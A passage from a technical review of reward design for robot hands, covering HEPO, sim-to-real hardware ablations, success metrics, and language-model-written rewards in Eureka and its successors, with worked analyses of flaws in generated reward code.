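Lee and colleagues changed how training uses the hand-written terms instead of changing the terms themselves. Their method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), trains two policies at the same time. A reference policy maximises only the shaped reward. The main policy maximises the task reward plus the shaped reward and is constrained to do at least as well on the task as the reference policy.

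At each step, the main policy receives

(1 + α)r + h

where r is the task reward, which in the hand tasks pays only for success, and h is the shaped reward. The factor α starts at zero. It rises when the main policy does worse on the task than the reference policy, and falls when it does better. The balance between the two rewards can therefore shift during training without a developer adjusting it by hand.

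The researchers tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. The tasks included cube reorientation with the Allegro and Shadow hands, 20 tasks for two hands, and several for walking and flying robots. Policies trained on the task reward alone generally did worse than those trained on the shaped reward alone. Policies trained on a fixed weighted sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than those trained on the shaped reward alone. HEPO did modestly better than the shaped reward alone, with a 62 per cent probability of beating it.

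Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, despite its theoretical guarantee. The test was not entirely fair to the method, because Lee and colleagues used the whole shaped reward as the potential. The original theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, but in the hand tasks the shaped reward also includes penalties on actions. A simpler potential, such as one based on the angle left to the target, might have worked better.

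HEPO's constraint also has a weakness, since any policy satisfies it when the reference policy's task reward is zero. This happens if the shaped reward trains the reference policy to hover just short of the target without reaching it. The main policy still receives a task reward of 1 for a success, but this hardly matters if the shaped reward gives several points per step for hovering. HEPO works best when the shaped reward already produces some success.

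A second experiment supports this interpretation. Twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet, and the researchers used each reward to train policies with HEPO and with PPO. On a scale where 1 is the performance from the original expert reward, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO 0.44. HEPO was clearly better for nine of the twelve rewards, but rewards that did well with one method tended to do well with the other (correlation 0.9). Two of the students had given the distance term the wrong sign, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet.

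The choice of reference policy also mattered. On three tasks, including the Allegro Hand, replacing the reference with a policy trained only on the task reward lowered performance, sometimes below that of the shaped reward alone, because a policy that rarely succeeds is easy to match.

### Few runs, few objects and interacting terms

Three training runs per condition are too few for a firm statistical conclusion. If a reward term had no effect, all three runs with it would still beat all three without it, or the reverse, one time in ten by chance. With five runs per condition, the probability falls to about one in 126. Chen, Lu and colleagues carried out 108 hardware trials per condition, but those trials came from only three policies, and repeating trials with the same policy does not show how much results would vary between training runs.

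Results from one object may not carry over to others. A duck has a smooth, curved body that slips easily, so the closeness weight that suited it might not suit a cube. Leaving out domain randomisation also makes the task easier. A policy that faces different friction in each episode might need a smaller energy penalty to start learning.

Reward terms can also depend on each other. Developers usually tune all the weights together, then remove one term and leave the others unchanged. The remaining weights may no longer suit the task, which can make the removed term look more important than it is. For example, a policy might fail without a success bonus only because the energy penalty is too high for the remaining rewards.

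Testing two changes separately and together can reveal such interactions. In the grasp-quality experiment on the real hand, adding the separate gains from the reward and the fingertip would predict 96 per cent success, but the two together reached 83 per cent. In simulation, where success required a full turn, the rate was 18.2 per cent with neither change, 40.8 with the reward, 38.8 with the fingertip and 71.0 with both, compared with the 61.4 per cent that adding the gains would predict. Their effects partly overlapped on hardware but reinforced each other in simulation, although the different success rules may explain some of this.

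Even a repeated ablation can give a different result in another system. Abuelsamen describes an example from policies that follow recorded human movements. ManipTrans starts training with no gravity and high friction, then gradually restores both to normal. DexMachina tested this schedule in its own system and found that it did no better than training without a schedule.

If a reward term encourages a grip that works only because the simulator's friction is unrealistic, an ablation in the same simulator will still show an improvement. Most of the comparisons here also measure performance by success, rotation or holding time, and a term that made the fingers squeeze twice as hard could improve all three.

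## Trials on physical hands

A hardware trial tests the strategy as well as the controller that carries it out. If a simulator models friction incorrectly, the same error is present in training and testing, so the test can't reveal a strategy that depends on it. On a physical hand, a light pinch that works only with unrealistic friction lets the cube slip, however accurately the motors follow their commands.

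A trial on a physical hand is a weaker test of the reward formula, because a real hand can hover just short of a target as easily as a simulated one.

A policy can also fail on hardware without having exploited anything. Handa and colleagues ran most of their trials with a worn-out thumb that had a loose wire. They had also left high-friction tape on the palm from another project. The cube stuck to the tape, and the fingers pushed harder to free it, until they removed the tape. To show that a policy had exploited the simulator's physics, they would have needed to correct the suspected error in the simulator and check whether the policy's reward fell.

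Grasps can be checked more cheaply in a second simulator. Abuelsamen describes two-handed grasps that succeeded 54 per cent of the time in Isaac Gym. When another team tried them in MuJoCo with lower friction, the grasps succeeded about half as often. Their success depended on the simulator, but the friction and the contact model both changed, so the comparison does not show which one mattered.

### OpenAI's randomisation experiment

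In the best-known hardware ablation, from 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies with the same reward but different kinds of domain randomisation, then ran each ten times on the Shadow Hand. The full randomisation varied friction by up to 30 per cent and masses by up to 50 per cent, and added sensor noise and "unmodelled effects", such as delayed commands, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block. The team alternated between the five policies during testing so that wear on the hand would affect them all.

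The last column below is the number of failed trials divided by the number of goals attempted. A trial fails if the hand drops the object or goes 80 seconds without reaching the goal.

| Training environment | Median goals in a row | Total goals in ten trials | Failures per 100 goals attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 | 188 | 4.6 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 151 | 6.2 |
| No physics randomisation | 2 | 35 | 22 |
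| No unmodelled effects | 2 | 35 | 22 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 11 | 48 |

In simulation, the fully randomised policy reached a median of 50 goals. Trials stopped at 50, so the medians may understate the gap between simulation and hardware.

Leaving out the delays, slack and pushes hurt performance as much as leaving out the variation in physics. A policy that acts as though its commands take effect immediately does so because it was trained without delays, which is different from exploiting the simulator. The experiment shows that policies come to depend on details of their simulator, but we cannot tell from the counts whether any of them had learned a strategy that real physics rules out.

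Leaving out sensor noise made little difference when a motion-capture system tracked the block. The median fell from 13 to 8.5, which could easily be chance. Leaving it out mattered more when the policy relied on cameras, where the median fell from 11.5 to 3.5.

A policy with a memory of recent steps also performed better, reaching a median of 13 goals, while one without it managed 3.5 and often got stuck. After five seconds of simulated handling, the contents of the memory correctly predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases. The policy had apparently learned to identify its conditions and adjust to them.

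Each row of the table describes a single trained policy, and a second training run could have given quite a different result. Handa and colleagues found that policies trained with the same settings but different random seeds varied a lot in performance on hardware. They suspect that many policies perform alike in simulation but behave differently in reality. If so, researchers cannot use the reward or the simulated score to identify which policies will work on a real hand.

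### Locking the wrist

OpenAI's policy was allowed to tilt the wrist, and the reward did not discourage tilting. On the real hand, the most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted downwards. The joint that tilts the wrist also broke most often, probably because it carried the most weight.

Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore trained a policy with that wrist joint locked. In simulation, locking it made almost no difference. Both policies had a median of 50 goals, with means of 43.4 for the free wrist and 44.2 for the locked one. On the real hand, locking the wrist raised the median from 13 to 28.5. Four of the ten free-wrist trials ended after six goals or fewer, whereas the worst locked-wrist trial reached nine. The locked-wrist policy also seemed to the team to handle the block more deliberately.

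The comparison has several weaknesses. The team struggled to train the locked-wrist policy from scratch, so they took a policy trained with the wrist free and trained it further with the wrist locked. The extra training may account for some of the improvement. They also tested the two policies at different times, and repairs often changed the hand. Each policy had only ten trials. If every locked-wrist trial is compared with every free-wrist trial, the locked wrist wins 68 per cent of the pairs, but by a rank test, a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

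Training from scratch was difficult, which suggests that a movable wrist made the task easier to learn, perhaps because the hand could use gravity to roll the block before it had learned to use its fingers well. The OpenAI team list "controlled use of gravity" among the skills their policy discovered. Tilting the wrist this way could help in simulation but often cause drops on hardware.

Locking the joint removed the risky movement without changing the reward. A penalty on wrist tilt might have had a similar effect, but the developers would have had to choose its weight with little guidance from simulation, because both versions did equally well there.

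### Grips that nobody rewarded

OpenAI's policy developed six types of human-like grasp, although its reward had no term for them. They ranged from a pinch between two fingertips to a power grasp, in which the whole hand closes around the object. These grasps appeared frequently when the wrist was locked.

For precise grips, the policy tended to use the little finger, whereas people usually prefer the index or middle finger. The Shadow Hand's little finger has an extra joint, which makes it more mobile than the index, middle and ring fingers. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that their system can rediscover human grasps and adapt them to the robot's hand. A reward for imitating human hands might have discouraged that adaptation.

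Another parallel with human behavior appeared in finger pivoting, where the hand holds an object between two fingers and turns it about the line joining them. The policy usually did this with the end segments of its fingers, as adults do. Young children tend to use segments nearer the palm.

The team identified these grips by watching the hand and did not report how often each occurred. The grips show that a reward for outcomes alone can produce skilled-looking handling, probably because the shapes of the hand and the block leave only a few reliable ways to turn the block. Other policies, however, have looked less skilled as their scores rose.

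### Higher scores with a less natural grip

Handa and colleagues repeated the cube task with an Allegro Hand and ordinary cameras. They compared randomisation ranges set manually with automatic domain randomisation, and tested each policy with ten trials on each of three days. The automatic method widened the range of the cube's friction multiplier from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.6, so a strategy that needed a high-friction cube would have failed in many training episodes.

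| Policy | Mean goals in a row, by day | Median goals in a row, by day |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 14.5, 9.5, 9.5 |
| Automatic ranges | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 14, 20.5, 12 |

The automatic ranges roughly doubled the mean, but the medians improved less. A few very long runs, including one of 112 goals, account for much of the difference. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged 35 goals in simulation, but on the real hand it sometimes got stuck with the cube in one position. For comparison, Handa and colleagues quote a median of 42 for the block policy that OpenAI trained in 2019 with its widest randomisation, using motion capture and a Shadow Hand.

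Handa and colleagues thought the policy with hand-set ranges moved slightly more smoothly and naturally than the better-scoring policy, which tended to cage the cube with its fingers. Caging hid the lettered faces from the cameras and made the cube's position harder to estimate, but it may be a safer way to hold a cube when its friction is unpredictable. The developers say they did not rigorously test these informal observations.

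### Drops from a hand facing down

In the *Visual Dexterity* trials without a table, the hand dropped a toy truck, whose shape was in the training set, in 23 per cent of attempts and an unfamiliar duck in 56 per cent. The developers collected 20 trials without a drop for each object, so the percentages probably correspond to 6 drops in 26 trials for the truck and 25 in 45 for the duck.

When the hand did not drop the duck, it turned the duck to within 0.4 radians of the target 75 per cent of the time. With drops counted as failures, the success rate was only about 33 per cent.

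The hand dropped the duck in about 20 per cent of simulated trials. Chen, Tippur and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the difference between the simulated and real results arose from the simulator's approximations or because the real duck was harder to handle. The two ducks had the same shape but may have had different friction, and a small change in friction matters a lot on a smooth, curved body. The simulator could therefore have modelled friction well and still produced the wrong drop rate for this duck.

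Abuelsamen reports that another team calibrated its simulator to a real robot several times, with varying accuracy. The policy from the most accurate calibration picked up an object in 8 of 10 attempts, and the policy from the least accurate one failed in all 10. The task was grasping rather than in-hand manipulation, but the comparison is one of the few that relate measured simulator error to success on hardware.

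### Replaying the motion without the controller

Most hardware trials test the strategy and the controller together. Wang, Yuan and colleagues collected real pen-spinning runs by replaying finger commands without feedback, which partly separates the two. If the pen turns during a replay, the motion itself works in real physics.

Replaying the recorded commands turned the pen at least half a turn in 47 per cent of trials, averaged over ten objects. A policy trained on the simulated runs, which reacted to the real hand's joint positions, succeeded in only 24 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the controller, which responded badly to a hand that did not behave like the simulated one. The comparison somewhat favours the replay, because Wang and colleagues had selected long-lasting runs and started the real trials from the same grasps.

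Training the policy further on 45 successful real runs raised its average success rate to 65 per cent. The developers concluded that domain randomisation alone could not close the gap for such a fast task. A policy trained on 75 real runs without simulation also fell short, succeeding in 15 to 27 per cent of trials on three unfamiliar objects.

In a separate comparison, the developers trained one policy without the penalty that keeps the pen level. At first glance, its spin looked much the same in simulation, but the pen tilted at certain points in each cycle, and the recorded commands hardly ever worked on the real hand. Without the penalty, the reward had favoured a motion with too little margin for error. This does not prove that the policy exploited the simulator's physics, because a tilted spin may be physically possible but too delicate to repeat without feedback.

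### Hardware results from 2026

Several of the strongest recent results came from touch or joint sensing instead of cameras. One is the 225 half-turns with Baoding balls. In another, Chen, Lu and colleagues achieved an 83 per cent success rate with specially shaped fingertips and a reward for secure grips.

Chen, Mukadam and colleagues found a way to use touch without simulating it. They trained a policy in simulation that received the object's position and orientation as input. They then ran it on a real hand, with cameras supplying that information, while the hand's touch sensors recorded every contact. They used these recordings to train a second network to produce the policy's internal summary of the object from touch and joint signals, so the final system needed no cameras.

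In continuous rotation, this improved performance by 182 per cent over policies that relied on joint sensing. One run lasted more than 220 seconds. After 17 seconds the fingers had pushed the object too high, so the hand loosened its grip and let the object settle. When the object later sank too low, the hand pushed it back up. A policy with only joint sensing dropped the object after 13 seconds.

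The gain in reorientation was less certain. The hand reached an average of 3.3 targets per trial with touch and 2.1 without it, over ten trials each, but the results varied from trial to trial by more than the difference between the averages.

In October 2026, He and colleagues reported that rearranging the fingers of a LEAP Hand symmetrically around the palm increased its average number of turns by 32 per cent over a human-like layout. In simulation, the symmetric hand had been only about 4 per cent better, which would have given a developer little reason to prefer either layout. The tests differed, however, because the simulated hands turned objects about many axes and the real ones about a single axis.

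### What a success count leaves out

Success counts are easier to interpret than shaped rewards, but they are also proxies for good handling. OpenAI counted a target as reached even if the block only passed through it, whereas *Visual Dexterity* required the object to stop there.

A little geometry shows how generous the passing rule is. Suppose a cube makes one full turn about an arbitrary axis. The fraction of all possible targets that it passes within an angle θ of is

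sin²(θ/2)

A cube that makes one full turn about a random axis passes within 0.4 radians, OpenAI's tolerance, of about 4 per cent of targets. A cube that stops in a random orientation comes that close to only 0.3 per cent, so passing near a target by luck is about 12 times as likely as stopping near one. Handa and colleagues drew their targets from all orientations and allowed up to 80 seconds for each. A hand that aimlessly turned the cube once a second, about a new random axis each time, and never dropped it would pass close enough to about 96 per cent of targets within the limit.

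Aimless tumbling would need more than 1,200 turns to reach 50 targets, so a long run is good evidence that the hand holds the cube securely, but weaker evidence that it turns the cube efficiently. The time per target would help distinguish secure holding from efficient turning.

Handa and colleagues trained their policy with a tolerance of 0.1 radians but tested it at 0.4. When they also required the cube to stay within tolerance for ten frames in a row, the average over the three days fell from about 25 goals to 19. They added this requirement to rule out successes caused by a momentary error in the camera's estimate, not to check that the cube had stopped. If a frame is one step of the policy, ten frames last a third of a second, so a cube turning straight through the target at up to about 2.4 radians per second would still pass.

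If the hand must stop at the target, the controller also has to recognise when it has got there. One object in *Visual Dexterity* looked nearly the same from opposite sides, and the hand sometimes stopped with it half a turn away from the target. Chen, Tippur and colleagues believe that misjudged stops caused more of the orientation error than poor finger movements did, so a hand could fail the test even if it turned the object well.

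The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On one of the objects in Wang and colleagues' pen-spinning tests, the policy with simulated practice was better at long spins and turned the object further on average than the policy trained only on real runs, 3.64 radians against 2.92. But it reached the half-turn needed for a success less often, in 47 per cent of trials against 63 per cent for the other policy.

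None of these measures shows how the fingers share the load. He and colleagues found that the thumb and middle finger of the human-like hand stayed in contact longest and carried more of the load, while the symmetric hand spread it more evenly. They point out that different patterns of contact can produce similar scores. Few developers measure these patterns. Among the papers where Abuelsamen could tell either way, only 12 per cent reported anything about whether the contact was physically plausible.

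### Incompatible criteria and missing trial counts

Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey found that 98 of its 113 papers state a success criterion, but no two state the same one. Some of the other 15 report only radians turned or time until a drop. One system for following recorded human motions reports its results under two sets of thresholds, and the success rate for the same attempts can differ by nearly 20 percentage points between them.

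Two results at the same tolerance are not necessarily comparable. Handa and colleagues used the same 0.4 radian tolerance as OpenAI, but their targets could be any orientation, while OpenAI's always had a flat face pointing up. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues used a tighter tolerance of 0.25 radians and their hand had no camera, so their 3.3 targets are not necessarily a worse result than OpenAI's 13.

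Of the 89 papers that report experiments on a real robot, 19 never give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give the number of trials per task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10. Newer papers are slightly more likely to report the number of trials, but that number has not grown.

Such small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. A hand that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent, using the interval that Abuelsamen recommends. With 20 trials each, a difference of 20 percentage points between two methods is not statistically significant. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least as large as 14 successes to 10 about one time in five. Detecting a difference between true success rates of 50 and 70 per cent with reasonable reliability would take about 90 trials of each method. Handa and colleagues rested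 their hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials, so a comparison of that size would need at least a dozen sessions.

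## Rewards written by language models

*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent considered the results suboptimal. A language model that writes code can do much of this design work. The best-known system for this is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues built around OpenAI's GPT-4.

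### How Eureka searches for a reward

GPT-4's prompt contains a short description of the task, general advice on writing rewards, and the part of the simulator's code that defines the available measurements, such as the object's orientation and the fingertip positions. It contains no existing reward function. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, and the system trains a policy on each one with PPO. The system then ranks the policies by a task score that GPT-4 cannot change. For cube turning, the score is the number of target orientations the hand reaches in a row, each to within 0.1 radians.

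Eureka sends the best of the 16 rewards back to GPT-4, along with the task score, episode length and value of each reward component, recorded at regular intervals during training. The prompt advises GPT-4 to rewrite the whole reward if the score stays near zero, rescale any component that is much larger than the others, and change or drop any that hardly varies. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task.

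Each candidate reward gets only one training run, so the search will sometimes select one that scored well by chance. The final reward gets five new runs, which largely keeps that luck out of the reported score.

### Results on the hand tasks

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 for a pair of Shadow Hands. Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the two-handed ones, or 83 per cent of the total. The abstract describes this as outperforming human experts, although the count includes ties. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka also had a higher average success rate than policies trained on the sparse reward, which gives credit only for success.

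Only three of the 29 tasks involve turning objects in the hand to a target orientation. They use an Allegro Hand, a Shadow Hand, and a pair of Shadow Hands holding one object each. Most of the others involve skills such as opening doors, catching objects and walking, so the 83 per cent figure is mainly evidence about those skills.

The comparison was biased in both directions. The PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could try 400 rewards and choose among them using the same score that decided the comparison, while the human rewards were fixed and no human developer got that many attempts.

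GPT-4 wrote better rewards when it received feedback between rounds. Writing 32 rewards at once gave lower scores than writing two rounds of 16. In another ablation, GPT-4 received the task score but no statistics on the separate reward components, and the average normalised score across the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. The losses were larger on tasks with many variables, such as those with hands.

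An example from the Shadow Hand shows how GPT-4 used the statistics. Its first reward had a single term for orientation, and the policy reached 9.29 targets in a row. GPT-4 judged the term mostly adequate and added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities. If ω is the object's speed in radians per second, the penalty is zero up to 5 and above that is

e^(−10(ω − 5))

This penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at 5.1 radians per second and less than 0.01 at 5.5. A hand that spins the object slightly too fast can therefore escape the penalty by spinning it even faster. The mistake would not show up in the statistics, because the penalty is close to zero for both slow and very fast objects. The score still rose to 10.43, but with one training run per reward, the gain could easily be due to chance.

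### Spinning a pen in simulation

Eureka's most famous result is a simulated Shadow Hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues replaced the cube in the standard task with a pen and left the physics settings unchanged. They first used Eureka to find a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and trained a policy with that reward.

They then trained the same policy further with the same reward, but the targets now followed a fixed sequence of waypoints around the spin. The hand completed a cycle by reaching every waypoint in order, and the sequence then repeated.

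The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the first-stage policy without further training nor a policy trained from scratch on the waypoints could complete a single cycle. The main spin shown on the *Eureka* project page is parallel to the palm, like the trick called a finger pass, and other videos there show spins about other axes.

All three policies used the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain the success. Training from scratch failed even though the reward evidently did support spinning. Similarly, pen spinning and finger gaiting failed to emerge when every episode began with the same grasp. The researchers supplied the two-stage plan and the waypoints themselves. The waypoints also remove one possible exploit, because a policy that rocked the pen back and forth between two of them would never bring it to the third.

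The paper prints several generated rewards but not the one for pen spinning. The reward named "ShadowHandPen" on the project page is for a different task, pulling the cap off a pen with two hands.

In its announcement, NVIDIA wrote that the hand could spin a pen "as well as a human can". The evidence in the paper is a count of cycles in simulation, with no human comparison. Wang and colleagues later spun pens with a physical hand, using a human-written reward and recordings from the real robot.

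### A high score from an unlikely formula

Ma and colleagues also measured how closely the generated rewards agreed with the human ones. They calculated both rewards for every step of a policy's training run and computed the correlation between them. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be lower on harder tasks. One reward for turning a cube with the Shadow Hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward, yet its normalised score was 1.45.

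That score is not a plain ratio. It is

(Eureka's score − sparse score) / |human score − sparse score|

so a value of 1.45 means that Eureka's gain over the sparse reward was 1.45 times the human reward's gain. If the sparse reward led to 2 targets in a row and the human reward to 10, for example, Eureka's would have led to 13.6.

The appendix prints the code, and its orientation term is strange. A simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and every orientation has two quaternions with opposite signs. The code multiplies the object's quaternion by the target's, number by number, and adds the results to get c. Depending on the signs, c is either cos(d/2) or −cos(d/2), where d is the angle still to go. The orientation reward is then

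e^(−0.5m), where m is the smaller of c and 1 − c

| Angle from target | Reward if c is positive | Reward if c is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 60° | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The reward rises steadily towards the target when c is negative, but when c is positive it is as high half a turn away as at the target, and lower in between. Which column applies depends only on how the simulator happens to store the two orientations.

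The fingertip term also has a fault. The reward falls as a fingertip moves away from the object, but beyond 10 centimetres the code treats the distance as zero and gives that fingertip the full reward. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies if any fingertip is that far away. With an orientation reward of 1, a hand with all its fingertips 8 centimetres from the object's centre earns 0.45 per step, but it would earn 0.50 if it moved them all beyond 10 centimetres.

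The policy probably did well because it had another source of reward. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later system based on Eureka, reports that the original Eureka added a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the language model wrote. If the bonus was 250, as in DeXtreme, one success was worth more than 150 steps at the maximum generated orientation reward.

The flat formula may even have helped. Under DeXtreme's closeness reward, a hand that needs more than about 76 steps per target gets more reward by hovering near the target than by reaching it. The generated reward gives so little for closeness that, with the same bonus, hovering would be better only if each target took well over a thousand steps. This could explain how a much cruder reward could outperform a human-written one of the DeXtreme type, though nobody has tested this explanation.

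The negative correlation is also less surprising than it sounds, because two rewards can assign different values to the same steps and still favour the same behaviour, as in potential-based shaping.

### Better weights or a different judge

Ma and colleagues suggest that human-written rewards are further from optimal on difficult tasks. Their strongest support comes from experiments in which Eureka revised a human-written reward. In a two-handed pouring task, GPT-4 kept the original three quantities (each hand's distance from its handle, and the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket) but changed their scales and weights, and success rose from 11 to 91 per cent. The researchers infer that people are good at choosing what to measure but less good at combining the measurements.

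But the search also made the developers rely on the task score instead of the reward, and the task score is itself a proxy for skill. For the Shadow Hand, the score is the number of targets reached. It does not measure how hard the fingers squeeze, whether the object stops at the target, or whether the fingertips sink into the object. Rewards written by people often include penalties on effort or sudden movement, partly to protect real motors. In this search, those penalties can only help if they increase the number of targets reached.

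A larger search is also more likely to find a flaw in the score. Suppose that one reward in 100 leads to a policy that exploits the simulator and scores very well. If the attempts are independent, a developer who tries ten rewards has about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one such policy, and a search that tries 400 has about a 98 per cent chance. The search would then select that policy.

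Neither Ma and colleagues nor Field and colleagues report an exploit in a hand trained on a generated reward, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred. The search discards a reward if an exploit lowers the task score, without anyone needing to watch the policy, and counts an exploit that raises the score as a success. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not match what people want, and they also tried replacing the automatic statistics with written human comments.

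### Safety requirements in the prompt

*DrEureka* (2024) extends the method to physical robots, including a LEAP Hand that rotates a cube. It adds safety requirements to the prompt, so the language model writes reward terms for safe behaviour as well as for the task. It also uses the model to help choose the domain randomisation.

The human-written reward in *LEAP Hand* is based on the cube's rotation speed, limited to between −0.25 and 0.25 radians per second. Turning the cube faster than 0.25 radians per second earns no extra reward, and at that speed a full turn takes about 25 seconds. The limit also caps the penalty for turning backward, so a policy could earn net reward by turning the cube slowly forward and then quickly snapping it back.

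When a prompt states a safety requirement in words, the language model chooses both the formula that expresses it and the formula's weight in the reward. Suppose one candidate reward has a strict torque penalty and produces five turns of the object, while another has a very small penalty and produces six. If candidates are ranked only by turns, the second wins, even though the prompt asked for safety. Selection enforces the requirement only if the score includes it or a person checks the behaviour.

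Domain randomisation is more useful for handling the simulator's errors, which a sentence about safety also does nothing to correct. The human-designed training varied the cube's mass and centre of mass, and the hand's friction, stiffness and damping. *DrEureka* added the friction of the cube and the joints, the bounciness of the cube and the hand, and the inertia of the motors. It searched friction values from 0 to 10, far beyond those of ordinary surfaces, so the range must be narrowed, or there may be no grip that works across all of it.

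### Generated rewards on a hand with touch sensors

Field and colleagues ran the most detailed hardware test. An Allegro Hand had to hold an object off its palm and rotate it about three axes, with the palm facing up or down. The human-written reward came from AnyRotate, and the researchers kept AnyRotate's training and transfer methods so that only the reward changed.

Eureka's original prompt failed with all five language models tested, and the best resulting policy averaged 0.18 turns per episode. The simulator exposed more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples, and the generated code often contained errors. The researchers added a full list of variables to the prompt. They also let the model scale the success bonus and the penalty for failing early, without showing it the conditions that triggered them. With both changes, every model produced a reward that led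 to more than five turns per episode.

| Reward written by | Turns in simulation | Holding time in simulation | Turns on real hand | Holding time on real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (AnyRotate) | 4.92 | 27.2 s | 0.99 | 20.0 s |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 s | 1.18 | 20.7 s |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 s | 1.28 | 23.8 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 s | 1.37 | 25.1 s |

The generated rewards led to faster rotation but earlier failures in simulation, and to more turns and longer holding times on the real hand. If the advantage had come from a fault in the simulator, it should have disappeared on hardware, so the result suggests that the human reward could be improved.

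However, the simulated score was a poor guide to which generated reward would work best on the real hand. DeepSeek's reward scored lowest of the three in simulation but highest on the real hand. The gains also varied with the hand's orientation. With the palm down, DeepSeek's policy made 1.78 turns about one axis, compared with 0.67 for the human reward and 0.46 for GPT-4o's. With the palm up, all three generated rewards did slightly worse than the human one about that axis. Each row of hardware results comes from a single trained policy, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

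Field and colleagues suggest that faster policies had learned to react quickly to small changes in contact, which helped once real sensors gave smoother signals. The generated rewards were also much shorter, with 5 to 12 variables compared with 66 in the human-written reward. They typically covered contact, the object's pose and success, while the human-written reward also penalised torque, mechanical work and departures from the starting hand pose. The trials measured only turns and holding time, so they do not show whether leaving out those penalties made the hand squeeze harder.

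### Mistakes in readable code

One of DeepSeek's intermediate rewards misstates its own tolerance. The tolerance is 0.2, which is described as about 11.5 degrees. That would be right for an angle in radians, but the code compares 0.2 with 1 − |cos(d/2)|, so the tolerance is really about 74 degrees. The error probably did little harm, because the simulator appears to give the success bonus only when the object meets the true condition.

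The contact terms are also flawed. One gives the most reward when exactly two fingertips touch the object, a change DeepSeek made "for better gaiting". Another, meant to measure stability, depends on how much contact varies among the four fingertips.

| Fingertips touching | Count reward | Stability reward | Total, with a small count penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
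| 2 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.44 |

Touching the object with no fingertips counts as perfectly stable. The hand can't exploit this for long, because losing all fingertip contact ends the episode. A more practical problem is that a hand holding the object with two fingertips has to add or remove one to change its grip, and each step spent doing so loses about 1.9 in reward. The terms therefore discourage the finger gaiting that DeepSeek's reward was meant to encourage. In training, the count reward averaged only 0.27, so the hand used exactly two fingertips roughly an eighth of the time.

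The feedback for the next round also contained an error. The code gives a bonus of up to 0.5 per step when the object moves slowly, but reports this bonus with a minus sign. DeepSeek therefore received statistics showing a steady penalty of 0.49 instead of a bonus. Newer language models should make fewer such errors, but the score would still leave out force and grip quality.

### Letting the model write the score

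Few later systems have tested generated rewards on in-hand manipulation. Abuelsamen finds that 22 of 34 papers from 2025 train dexterous hands mainly from human demonstrations, which reduces the need for a reward. *RF-Agent* (2026) still searches for one, and organises the search as a tree. It can therefore return to an earlier reward and develop it in another direction, whereas Eureka continues only from the best reward of the latest round.

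In *GenDexHand* (2025), which uses a Shadow Hand mounted on a robot arm, a language model writes the dense reward, the extra observations for the policy, and the function that decides whether the policy has succeeded. This removes Eureka's need for a human-written score, but the reward and the success test can now share the same misunderstanding. If the model takes "rotate the bottle" to mean any change in the bottle's angle, the reward will encourage the hand to knock the bottle over, and the test will count that as success.

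## Human demonstrations and judgements in place of written terms

People can recognise good handling more easily than they can write a formula for it. They can teach a robot some of what they know by demonstrating a movement for it to copy, or by choosing the better of its attempts. Developers have used demonstrations much more widely than judgements.

### Demonstrations from a glove

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) compared shaped rewards with demonstrations on a simulated five-fingered hand. The four tasks were moving a ball to a target, hammering in a nail, opening a door and turning a pen to a target orientation. For each of the first three, people wearing a sensor glove in virtual reality recorded 25 successful demonstrations.

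The DAPG method first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. Policies trained only this way usually failed because small errors led them into situations the demonstrations did not cover. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy with a reward only for success, while an extra term pulls it towards the demonstrated actions. The weight on this term shrinks by about 5 per cent per training round, so the policy can eventually depart from what it copied.

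The table gives the hours of simulated robot time needed to reach 90 per cent success.

| Task | Shaped reward, no demonstrations | Success-only reward, with demonstrations | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 98 | 5.8 | 17 times |
| Hammer a nail | 50 | 6.1 | 8 times |
| Open a door | 16.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 times |
| Turn a pen | 96 | 3.3 | 29 times |

The pen task, the only one of the four that involves turning an object within the hand, had no human demonstrations. People found it hard to demonstrate without feeling the pen, so the researchers took the demonstrations from a policy they had trained for a long time on a shaped reward. The 3.3 hours do not include that training. The largest speed-up in the table therefore came from copying a policy trained on a written reward.

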